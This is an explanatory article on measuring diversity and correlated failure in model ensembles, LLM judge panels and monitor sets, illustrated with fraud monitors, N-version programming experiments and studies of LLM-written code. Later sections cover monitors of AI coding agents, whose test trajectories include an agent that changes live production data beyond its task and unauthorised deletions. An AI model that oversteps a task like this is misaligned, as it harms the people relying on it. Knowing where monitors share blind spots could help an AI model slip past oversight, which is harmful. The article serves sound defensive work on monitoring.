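# Measuring diversity and failure independence in model ensembles and monitor sets

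## What it means for models to fail independently

Engineers who do not fully trust one machine-learning model often add others and combine the outputs into a single decision. The resulting set is called an ensemble when a program averages or counts the predictions of several classifiers, a jury when language models grade answers, and a monitor set when models watch another system for trouble. Here, "panel" refers to any such set, and "member" to each model in it. People build panels in the hope that one member will catch what another misses. How well this works depends on how often the members fail on the same inputs, which engineers can measure.

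Suppose a bank checks every card payment with two fraud models and blocks the payment if either one flags it. Each is a monitor, meaning a model that reads another system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags the harmful or faulty ones. A monitor can fail by not flagging a fraudulent payment (a miss) or by flagging a legitimate one (a false alarm). A fraud succeeds only if both monitors miss it. A joint failure is a case on which two or more members of an ensemble or monitor set fail. For a pair, the rate of joint failures is called the double-fault rate.

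Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on systems of many AI agents, starts with a client who sends three engineers to inspect a bridge and takes their agreement as evidence that the bridge is sound. But inspectors who share a blind spot will also agree, and someone reading their reports can't tell whether they agree because the bridge is sound or because they all missed the same flaw.

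### The joint-failure formula

The two monitors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of fraudulent payments. Failures are independent when the chance of a joint failure equals the product of the separate failure rates, here p₁p₂. In that case, knowing that one monitor missed a fraudulent payment does not help predict whether the other missed it too.

To measure departures from this, record each monitor's result on each fraud as 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Phi (φ) is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two columns. The average of their product is the joint failure rate, so their covariance is the joint failure rate minus p₁p₂. A column of 0s and 1s with mean p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Phi is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and rearranging gives:

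joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Credit analysts use the same relation to calculate the chance that two borrowers default together, as in the Open Risk Manual's *Default Correlation*. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a preprint on panels of language models that certify changes to computer infrastructure, applies it to validators. As a cautious default, it treats φ as high, up to 1, when the panel's members come from one model family and there is no better evidence.

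Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of frauds. If their misses are independent, 1% of frauds get past both. If φ is 0.4, the second term adds 0.4 × 0.09, or 3.6 percentage points, so 4.6% get past both. Out of 1,000 fraudulent payments, that is 46, where a bank that simply multiplied the two miss rates would expect 10. The second monitor misses 46% of the payments the first one missed, instead of 10%. It is still well worth having, because it reduces the number of missed frauds from 100 to 46. At φ = 1, both monitors would miss the same 100 payments and the second would be useless.

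For a given positive φ, assuming independence underestimates joint failures by a larger factor as the members improve. If each monitor misses 1% of frauds, independence gives a joint rate of 0.01%, while φ = 0.4 gives about 0.41%, roughly forty times as much. This matters greatly to designers of safety systems, who work with small failure rates and would like to multiply them. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, explain that independence is attractive because three versions of a program that each fail on one demand in a hundred would together fail on one in a million, and the builder would only have to demonstrate the one-in-a-hundred rate for each.

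Phi can also be negative, when the members tend to miss different cases, and the joint rate then falls below the product. The negative range is small. For two monitors that each miss 10% of cases, the lowest possible φ is −0.11, where the joint rate is zero.

False alarms follow the same formula with their own rates and their own φ, which may differ from the φ for misses. Because the bank blocks a payment when either monitor flags it, correlation between false alarms helps. If each monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest payments, the bank blocks 9.75% of them under independence but 7.85% at φ = 0.4, because more of the mistakes fall on the same payments. If the bank instead blocked a payment only when both monitors flagged it, correlation between false alarms would cause it to block more honest payments, while correlation between misses would let fewer frauds through. A claim that two models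 "fail independently" therefore needs to specify the kind of failure.

The formula also covers only two members. For three or more, Chen (2026) proves in a preprint, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, that the separate failure rates and all the pairwise correlations together do not determine how often every member fails at once. Suppose the bank adds a third monitor that also misses 10% of frauds, and φ is zero for every pair, so each pair jointly misses 1%. If the three monitors were fully independent, all three would miss 0.1% of frauds. But with the same pairwise figures, all three miss 1% if every pair's joint misses are the same payments, and they miss none if the pairs' joint misses never overlap.

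### Random faults and design faults

The simplest panel consists of identical copies, which work very well against some kinds of fault. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, considers an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough on its own. If each pump fails to start with probability p and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability p². Independence is a reasonable first guess for faults caused by wear or chance, since a bearing that fails in one pump doesn't affect the other.

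Even for hardware, independence is only a guess. Two pumps may both fail because they share a careless maintenance crew or a flooded room. Reliability engineers allow for this with a "beta factor", the probability that a failure in one channel comes with failure of the others from a common cause. It ranges from 0.07 to 0.4 in the hardware data that Littlewood cites. He repeats a calculation for a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in a thousand demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail on up to 1.8% of demands. With a realistic allowance for common causes, that limit falls to 0.5%.

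Design faults, however, are present in every copy, and the same conditions trigger them. All software faults are design faults, because programs do not wear out. Littlewood (2002), in *On Diversity, and the Elusiveness of Independence*, concludes that exact copies of a program will always fail together. In the formula, φ is then 1, and the spare copy does not reduce the chance of failure.

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996, failed after about 40 seconds because its main and backup inertial reference systems had the same software fault. These units, which measure the rocket's attitude and movement, had identical hardware and software, with one active and the other on standby. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), a piece of code that had no purpose after lift-off tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer.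 The number depended on horizontal velocity, and it was too large to fit because Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster early in its flight than Ariane 4, for which the software was written. The standby unit shut down first. The active unit met the same error in the next 72-millisecond data cycle and shut down too, so the flight computer had no working unit to switch to. The Board found that the programme habitually addressed only random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit at the first error is sensible if the spare is healthy, but here both units ran the same faulty code.

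A trained model is more like the Ariane software than the pump. Its weights are a fixed design, so a second copy with the same weights and the same prompt has the same blind spots. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so running the model again can correct an unlucky answer, but it cannot make up for something the model never learned.

### Three things called diversity

If copies share their faults, the natural remedy is to choose members that differ, a property usually called diversity. Kuncheva and Whitaker, in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, studied ten statistics for diversity and observed that it has no generally accepted formal definition. Strigini (2007), in *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components*, attributed some of the confusion to engineers using the word both for the failure pattern they want and for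 the steps they take to get it. He described a chain in which differences in the development process lead to differences between the finished programs, which in turn lead to differences in how those programs fail.

Members of a model ensemble can differ in how they were built, what they decide, and where they fail. Vendor, architecture, training data and random seed are differences in how they were built. Disagreement is the share of cases on which two members decide differently. The joint failure rate measures how often both fail on the same case, and it is the only one of these that enters the formula, through φ.

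Models that are built differently may or may not fail differently. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a preprint, started from the expectation that a judge from another model family would share fewer errors with the existing judge. Instead, the most similar errors came from a Gemma model and a Qwen model, which have different developers. Two Qwen models of different sizes had less similar errors. This comparison shows that choosing a model from another family doesn't always reduce shared errors, but it covers far too few models to support the opposite rule. Even models that differ can fail together if they rely on the same bad data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), another preprint, uses "nominal diversity" for differences in checkpoint, prompt, persona or seed, and points out that three distinct models reading one corrupted data feed are still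 exposed to a single fault. Similarly, the bank's two monitors could come from different developers and still both clear a payment because the merchant's record was false.

Disagreement is measured from the members' actual outputs, but it mixes their accuracy with their overlap in failures. On a yes-or-no decision, two members with failure rates p₁ and p₂ disagree at a rate of p₁ + p₂ minus twice their joint failure rate. Two monitors that each miss 10% of frauds, and miss 1% together, disagree on 18% of frauds. Two weaker monitors that each miss 30%, and miss 21% together, also disagree on 18%. By disagreement alone, the two pairs look equally diverse, but the second lets through twenty-one times as much fraud as the first.

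Teams that never speak to each other can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Independent development therefore doesn't guarantee independent failures, although Littlewood recalled in 1996 that builders of fault-tolerant software used to claim it did.

### Voting and the Condorcet jury theorem

Either of the bank's monitors can stop a payment on its own. Many panels vote instead, and the usual argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. His jury theorem covers groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then a larger group is more likely to choose correctly (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it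 grows. When each voter is right 90% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 97.2% of the time, among five 99.1%, and among nine 99.9%.

Those figures depend mostly on independence, which is easy to assume mistakenly. Secret ballots do not provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who have no influence on each other may still respond to a common cause, such as the same misleading witness or the same habits of thought, and their errors will then coincide. The same is true of two models that never see each other's answers.

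Cases that tend to mislead every member can remove almost all the benefit of a majority vote. Suppose each member of a panel of nine is still right 90% of the time overall, but is right 98% of the time on nine cases in ten and only 18% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Suppose also that the members' errors are independent within each kind of case. The majority is then right on nearly all the ordinary cases and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy is 90.1%, compared with 99.9% if errors were independent across all cases. Adding members would not help, because a larger panel is even more likely to be wrong on the misleading cases.

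Language-model panels seem to behave more like this than like Condorcet's jury. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a preprint, cites the theorem as the rationale for such panels, and finds that nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two or three independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), also a preprint, a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. All fifteen were wrong together on 1.6% of the questions, which is better evidence of shared errors than the vote's shortfall, because weak models can lower a vote's accuracy even when they err independently. If the models had failed independently, all fifteen would have been wrong together on fewer than one question in 100,000, even if every model except the best had been right only half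 the time. Some of the 1.6% may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong at once, but the models that missed a question also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

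## Why separately built systems fail on the same inputs

Engineers tried to get independent failures from ordinary software long before anyone tried it with language models. In N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed in the 1970s, separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification. A computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority output. By the mid-1980s, paired programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, but nobody had run an experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently.

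### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had students write 27 versions of the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program reads simulated radar reflections and determines whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To enter the experiment, each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a trusted reference program.

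The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Knight and Leveson used the 27 separate failure rates to calculate the chance that two or more versions would fail on the same input if failures were independent. That chance is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that no version fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. With the published failure counts, it comes to about 126 of the million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight versions failed together on two of those. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

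Versions from different universities also failed on the same inputs. Version 3, from Virginia, failed on 2,297 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures were independent, they would have failed together on about two inputs, but they did so on 325, which makes φ about 0.22. Version 7, also from Virginia, failed on only 71 inputs, and two Irvine versions failed on every one of them. Many other pairs never failed on the same input.

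Many of the shared faults were subtle misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do. This mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on only 37, all of which were among the 231. The same misunderstanding can therefore cause different numbers of failures in different programs, so counting shared mistakes in the code is a poor substitute for counting joint failures.

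Voting still removed most of the failures. On average, the majority vote of three versions failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single version. But the voted failure rate was more than thirty times the roughly 0.0001% expected if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) also point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions.

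### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected to the experiment in several papers. Knight and Leveson quoted these objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly objected to how the students had worked. They called the experiment a classroom exercise with no common development standard and too little testing, and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The average failure rate in one of Kelly's experiments was 27%, although Knight and Leveson conceded that he may have picked difficult inputs. The 200 tests were only an entry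 requirement, and the students had already tested their own programs.

The critics also had results from their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. But this counts faults in the code, whereas a voter compares only outputs, and two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA group had tested its failures for independence. They added that the group's 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ than the six-page specification Knight and Leveson had used.

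Joseph raised a better point about what counts as a joint failure. If two of three versions fail but give different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and can at least report a problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when it needs to has still failed. Who is right depends on whether the system has a backup. On the A310, a disagreement between the two programs disconnected them and backup procedures took over, so detecting the failure was enough. An aircraft without such a backup would need a correct answer. The distinction doesn't arise for panels that make yes-or-no decisions, because any two members that are wrong on the same input give the same wrong answer.

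The best evidence on process quality came from a later NASA-led experiment, in which teams at four universities wrote 20 versions using a method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, Kelly took part, and the group also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on programs written by language models, cites a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk in which better training, stable specifications and cleaner development protocols greatly reduced the number of coincident failures. A careful process therefore seems to make joint failures rarer, as the critics argued, without making failures independent.

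### Difficulty and the Eckhardt–Lee model

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee had turned this idea into a probability model in 1985, and Littlewood and colleagues explained the model step by step.

Imagine all the programs that a team might write for a given specification, each with some probability of being the one it actually writes. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the chance that a program drawn at random from this population fails on x. Two teams that work separately make two independent draws, so the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Inputs also arrive at random, so the overall joint failure rate is the average of θ² across inputs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives:

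joint failure rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the failure rate of an average program. The first term is therefore the joint failure rate under independence, and the variance of difficulty is the excess over that rate. Unless every input is equally difficult, this variance is positive, and even programs built in complete isolation will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

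Nothing in this argument is specific to programs. Suppose the bank picks its two fraud monitors at random from the many that developers might have built. Nine frauds in ten are ordinary, and a random monitor misses each of them with a chance of 0.01. The tenth is well disguised, and a random monitor misses it with a chance of 0.5. The average miss rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or 5.9%.

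If misses were independent, both monitors would miss 0.059², or 0.35%, of frauds. The actual joint rate is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0251, or 2.5%.

That is seven times as many, and it corresponds to a φ of 0.39. Almost all of the joint misses are disguised frauds.

The monitors' misses are correlated, even though neither monitor influences the other, because a miss by the first makes it more likely that the fraud is a disguised one. Before either monitor has looked, there is a 10% chance that the fraud is disguised. Once the first has missed it, that chance is 85%, and the chance that the second will miss it too rises from 5.9% to 43%. Within each type of fraud, disguised or ordinary, the misses are independent. Whether to correct a measured correlation for difficulty therefore depends on what the measurement is for, but the bank faces a mix of both types, so both monitors will miss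 2.5% of all frauds.

The model describes an average pair of programs, but particular pairs can be much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with four possible programs and five possible inputs. A random program fails 0.58% of the time, and a random pair fails together 0.37% of the time, compared with 0.003% if failures were independent. Two of the four programs fail on exactly the same inputs, while another shares no failures with the rest. Testing the actual programs would show which ones to combine.

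Littlewood and colleagues doubted that engineers could use the model to predict a real system's reliability. Estimating θ for a new project would take many independently written programs, and few projects could afford two. They concluded that engineers have to measure the finished pair's reliability directly, which takes many test cases when failures are rare.

### Forced diversity and the Littlewood–Miller model

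If both monitors come from the same population, difficulty can only hurt. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs from two different development methods, A and B. Each method has its own population of possible programs and therefore its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. The chance that both programs fail on input x is now θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and averaging over inputs gives:

joint failure rate = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

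The covariance, which replaces the variance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and the two systems fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the bank now takes one monitor from each of two methods, perhaps one that studies the text of the order and one that studies the history of the card. Each method still misses 1% of the frauds it finds easy and half of the 10% it finds hard, so each monitor's miss rate is still 5.9%. If no fraud is hard for both, then 20% of frauds are hard for one monitor only, and both monitors miss them with a chance of 0.5 × 0.01. The other 80% are easy for both. The joint miss rate is 0.2 × 0.005 + 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.00108, or about 0.11%, which is less than a third of the rate under independence. The result changes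 quickly if the hard frauds overlap:

| Share of each method's hard frauds that are also hard for the other | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| All | 2.51% |
| Half | 1.31% |
| One in ten | 0.35% (the same as independence) |
| None | 0.11% |

Even when the two methods share only half of their hard frauds, the pair misses nearly four times as many frauds as it would if their misses were independent. In this example, the pair does better than independence only if the methods share fewer than one in ten of their hard frauds.

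Engineers call the deliberate use of different methods "forced diversity". A manager might require each team to use a different programming language or testing regime, for example. Airbus did this for the flight-control software of the A320. Boeing considered diverse software for the 777 but decided against it, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

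A different method reduces shared failures only if it changes which inputs are hard. A programmer who misunderstands the geometry of three points on a line will misunderstand it in any programming language. The choice of language still has some effect. Almeida and colleagues compared thousands of programs submitted to a programming-contest website. Pairing a C program with a C++ program often gained little over pairing two in the same language, but pairing C++ with the less similar Java or Pascal brought the results closer to independence.

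### Programs written by language models

Language models can write thousands of programs for the price of a few human-written ones, which removes the main obstacle to estimating difficulty. Three preprints from summer 2026 took advantage of this.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The original specification was given to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200-test screening, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Among the 21 versions that failed at all, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. That count is possible only if 16 of the versions all had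 identical failures, even though they came from different agents and were written in different languages. The most common mistake was to confuse the circle that passes through three points with the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped, as in the original. The average version failed on 387 inputs, and the average three-version vote failed on 131. About 68% of the possible sets of three never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions. But these results come from a single problem whose specification has been public for forty years.

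Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a much broader study, with 224 contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They chose problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for most models, discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, and combined the rest into sets of three or five that voted on each test. They then calculated the improvement from voting, meaning how much more often a set solved the whole problem than its average member did. Their main measure is this improvement divided by the improvement expected if failures were independent.

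Sets of three achieved 0.43 of the expected gain and sets of five 0.44. In absolute terms, the average program passed every test 88% of the time, a vote of three 90%, and a vote of five 91%. When one model wrote all the versions, the share of the expected gain fell to 0.27 for three and 0.24 for five. Changing the language made less difference than changing the model, and changing the prompt made hardly any:

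| What the versions had in common | Share of expected gain, three versions | Share of expected gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Two or more models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The independence baseline assumes that all the tests for a problem are equally hard. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from differences in difficulty, the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, and would appear even if the models had nothing in common except the problem.

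Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures were more correlated on edge cases, meaning inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. The correlation score was 3.39 on edge cases and 2.04 on ordinary inputs, but much of this difference could come from the number of tests. For a pair of programs and T tests, the score equals φ × √(T − 1), so it rises with the number of tests even if φ stays the same. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about twenty-one edge cases, enough to raise a score of 2.04 to about 3.0 on its own.

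Reading through some 650 faulty programs showed that different failures often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs made the same mistake of using a grid's overall size and ignoring how its values were arranged.

No combination of models beat the best single one. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, passed every test 98% of the time by itself, and the strongest pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, did so 97% of the time. None of the twelve models tested was among the largest frontier models. The stronger ones shared fewer failures with the others, so newer models might combine better. However, several programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

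Almeida and colleagues studied only three contest problems, but in more depth. They had 14 models write programs in four languages and compared these programs with ones people wrote before language models were in common use. Like the bank's monitors, a pair fails only when both programs fail. They divided the average failure rate of single programs by that of pairs, so a higher ratio means the second program helps more. If failures are independent, the ratio is one divided by the failure rate of a single program.

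On one problem, where single programs failed once in 10,000 tests on average, two independent programs would both fail 10,000 times less often than a single program. The measured ratio was 168 for two human programs, 3,345 for two model-written programs, and 6,342 for one of each. The difficulty functions help explain why mixing worked. On each of 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43% of the human programs failed, but only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models did. The same 3,725 tests were also hard for the smaller open-weight models, so model-written programs do not form a single population. On another problem, mixed pairs again did best but were far from independent. When single programs failed once in 100,000 tests, the ratio for mixed pairs was 407, compared with 100,000 under independence.

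Forcing the models to use different programming languages also helped. On the first problem, pairing C++ programs with Java programs gave a ratio of 44,378, compared with the 20,000 expected under independence. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, made model-written programs fail together less often on two of the three problems. It made no difference when a model-written program was paired with a human-written one, and it reduced the number of usable programs.

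Some of the mixed human and model pairs also did better than independence would predict, which is possible when Littlewood and Miller's covariance is negative. But Almeida and colleagues warn that the largest ratios can mislead, because a single type of fault can largely determine the ratio when only very reliable programs are left in a pool. They call their most extreme result deceptive. Human programs paired with open-weight models reached a ratio of more than 2.9 million, when independence would give 100,000. The open-weight models failed often, but rarely on the same tests as the human programs, and almost all of the pair's reliability came from the human program.

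## Choosing the failures, the thresholds and the number of test cases

Knight and Leveson could count joint failures because they had the result of every version on every input. To do the same for a panel of models, engineers need a table with one row per case and one column per member. Each cell holds the same value that goes into φ, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A row with two or more 1s is a joint failure.

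Testing each member separately is no substitute, because two failure rates do not reveal whether the members failed on the same cases. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe this gap in medicine, where researchers often evaluate two tests in different studies and so cannot tell how often both miss the same patient. Their own example has the full record. Doctors around Oxford used the same stool test twice on 1,309 patients with symptoms, and hospital records showed which of them had bowel cancer. Grouping the identical rows gives:

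| First test | Second test | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 8 | 63 |
| Positive | Negative | 1 | 66 |
| Negative | Positive | 0 | 48 |
| Negative | Negative | 1 | 1,122 |

Teams can also fill such a table from past logs, reviewed tasks and deliberate attacks, with a separate φ for each domain of work, as *Semantic Quorum Assurance* proposes. But logs can have gaps. If a system runs its second monitor only on cases that the first one flagged, the log won't contain the second monitor's results on cases the first one missed. And a case that every monitor missed may never reach a reviewer. In a test, engineers should therefore run every member on every case.

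### Separate tables for misses and false alarms

Monitors can miss only bad cases and raise false alarms only on good ones, so each kind of failure needs its own table. Pooling good and bad cases makes competent monitors look dependent. Suppose a test set is half frauds and half honest payments, each of the bank's two monitors flags 90% of the frauds and 5% of the honest payments, and their mistakes are independent within each half. Across the whole set, each monitor flags 47.5% of payments and both flag 40.6%, compared with the 22.6% expected if their flags were independent. The correlation between their flags is 0.72, only because both monitors can usually tell frauds from honest payments.

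*A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the general formula for two tests in a mixed population. If the mistakes are independent within each group, it implies that:

covariance of flags = π(1 − π)(s₁ − f₁)(s₂ − f₂)

Here π is the share of bad cases, s is the share of bad cases that a monitor flags, and f is the share of good cases that it flags. Monitors appear more dependent the better they separate bad cases from good ones, and two perfect monitors would have a correlation of 1.

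Recording failures instead of flags reduces this problem but does not remove it. If both monitors miss 40% of frauds and wrongly flag 2% of honest payments, pooling equal numbers of frauds and honest payments gives φ = 0.22, even if the monitors' mistakes are independent within each group. If one monitor instead misses 2% of frauds and wrongly flags 40% of honest payments, pooling gives φ = −0.22, and the pair looks complementary only because one monitor is stricter.

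Separate tables also give a separate φ for each kind of failure. In the Oxford data, φ is 0.67 among patients with cancer and 0.48 among those without. But the first figure depends on the one patient whose cancer both tests missed. If the second test had caught it, φ would have been −0.11.

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) compared nine COVID-19 antibody tests in pairs. Among infected people, both tests were positive, on average, 1.42 times as often as they would be if the tests were independent. Among uninfected people, the same ratio for both tests being negative was 0.99, but this is little evidence of independence. Each test was negative for about 95% or more of uninfected people, so the ratio would have been close to 1 even if all the false alarms had been for the same people. Counting the cases where both tests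 gave a false alarm would have been more informative.

### How the combining rule changes what matters

A panel's rule for raising an alarm determines which joint failures are harmful:

| Rule for raising an alarm | The panel misses a bad case if | The panel raises a false alarm if |
|---|---|---|
| Any member flags the case | every member misses it | at least one member flags it |
| Every member flags the case | at least one member misses it | every member flags it |
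| At least two of three members flag the case | two or more miss it | two or more flag it |

When any single flag raises an alarm, the set misses a problem only if every monitor misses it, so overlap in misses is harmful. Overlap in false alarms is helpful because it lowers the total false-alarm rate. A single diversity score for all mistakes would mix these two effects. If two monitors each wrongly flag 2% of honest payments, the pair flags 2% when their false alarms coincide completely, 3.96% when they are independent, and 4% when they never coincide. With ten such monitors, the range would be 2% to 20%. Böttcher and colleagues use the Boole–Fréchet inequalities to obtain such upper and lower limits, which are the tightest possible when only the separate rates are known.

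A majority vote can do worse than each of its members. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of frauds, and whenever one misses a fraud, exactly one other misses it too. Each pair then misses the same 5% of frauds, so the majority vote misses 15%.

### Setting the thresholds

Many monitors return a score, and engineers choose a threshold above which a score counts as a flag. If a strict monitor and a lenient one have the same threshold, the strict one will usually have fewer misses and more false alarms, so comparing their misses partly measures how strict each monitor is.

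Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) found large differences of this kind. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, had 16 language models rate 2,904 trajectories, which are records of AI coding agents at work, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic harm). To make them, a language model had inserted faults such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions into real coding sessions. In one trajectory, the agent's task was to fix a bug and write tests, but it also ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. In another, the agent saved a website token that is public by design. Sonnet and Opus are Claude models from Anthropic, Gemini comes from Google and GPT from OpenAI:

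| Model | Production pipeline (reference score 8) | Public token (reference score 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If every score of 7 or more counts as a flag, only GPT-5.5 catches the pipeline incident, and it also raises a false alarm about the token. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both miss the incident at that threshold, but they catch it at a threshold of 5 without raising a false alarm about the token. No threshold separates the two trajectories for Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, because each model gave both trajectories the same score. Two examples are too few to rank the models, and Apollo left yes-or-no detection for later work.

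A fairer comparison gives every member the same false-alarm limit. Engineers set aside some good cases and adjust each member's threshold until it flags, for example, 2% of them. They then fix the thresholds and count misses on the bad cases. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a preprint on monitors for failing model-training runs, used held-out data in this way to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs. At that limit, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures, excluding one monitor that had an unfair advantage because it measured the same quantity that defined 38 of the 100 failures.

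A threshold chosen this way still leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain. If a monitor flags 20 of 1,000 good cases, its true false-alarm rate could be from about 1.2% to 3.1%. If the monitor gives whole-number scores, there may also be no threshold that produces exactly 2%. Giving each member the same false-alarm budget does not determine the panel's total rate, because two monitors at 2% each can produce up to 4% together. To measure the panel's gain over its best member, engineers need to raise the members' thresholds until the panel produces no more false alarms than that member did alone.

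### Correlated scores and shared misses

Correlating the scores directly avoids the need to choose thresholds. Apollo did this and found rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 among the Sonnet and Opus models. Some of this agreement is harmless, since any two competent monitors will give higher scores to worse incidents. Apollo therefore also subtracted each score from the reference severity and correlated the differences. These correlations still reached 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern.

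Even the correlation of these differences is not the same as an overlap of misses, which depends only on whether each bad case falls below the threshold. Suppose three monitors score five bad cases, and a score of 7 or more is a flag:

| Bad case | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Monitor A's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with B's and zero with C's. Yet A and B never miss the same case, while A and C both miss case 1 and nothing else. B is therefore the better partner for A at a bank that blocks a payment when either monitor flags it.

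### Artefacts that imitate or hide dependence

Wrong labels can make models or monitors appear to fail together when they didn't, as the answer key may have done for the questions on Colombian law. Suppose 1% of the payments labelled as fraud in a test set are honest. Two monitors each miss 5% of real frauds, independently of each other, and wrongly flag 2% of honest payments. The mislabelled cases raise their measured joint miss rate from 0.25% to 1.2%, and φ from 0 to 0.15.

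Wrong labels can also hide dependence. Apollo's reference severities came from a pipeline of several language models that had details of each inserted fault. The pipeline matched the judgement of Apollo's staff in 99 of the 100 cases they reviewed by hand, but Apollo warns that a model scores well by agreeing with the pipeline even when the pipeline is wrong. If the models that write the labels make the same mistake as the monitors, that mistake becomes the label and the table does not count the joint failure.

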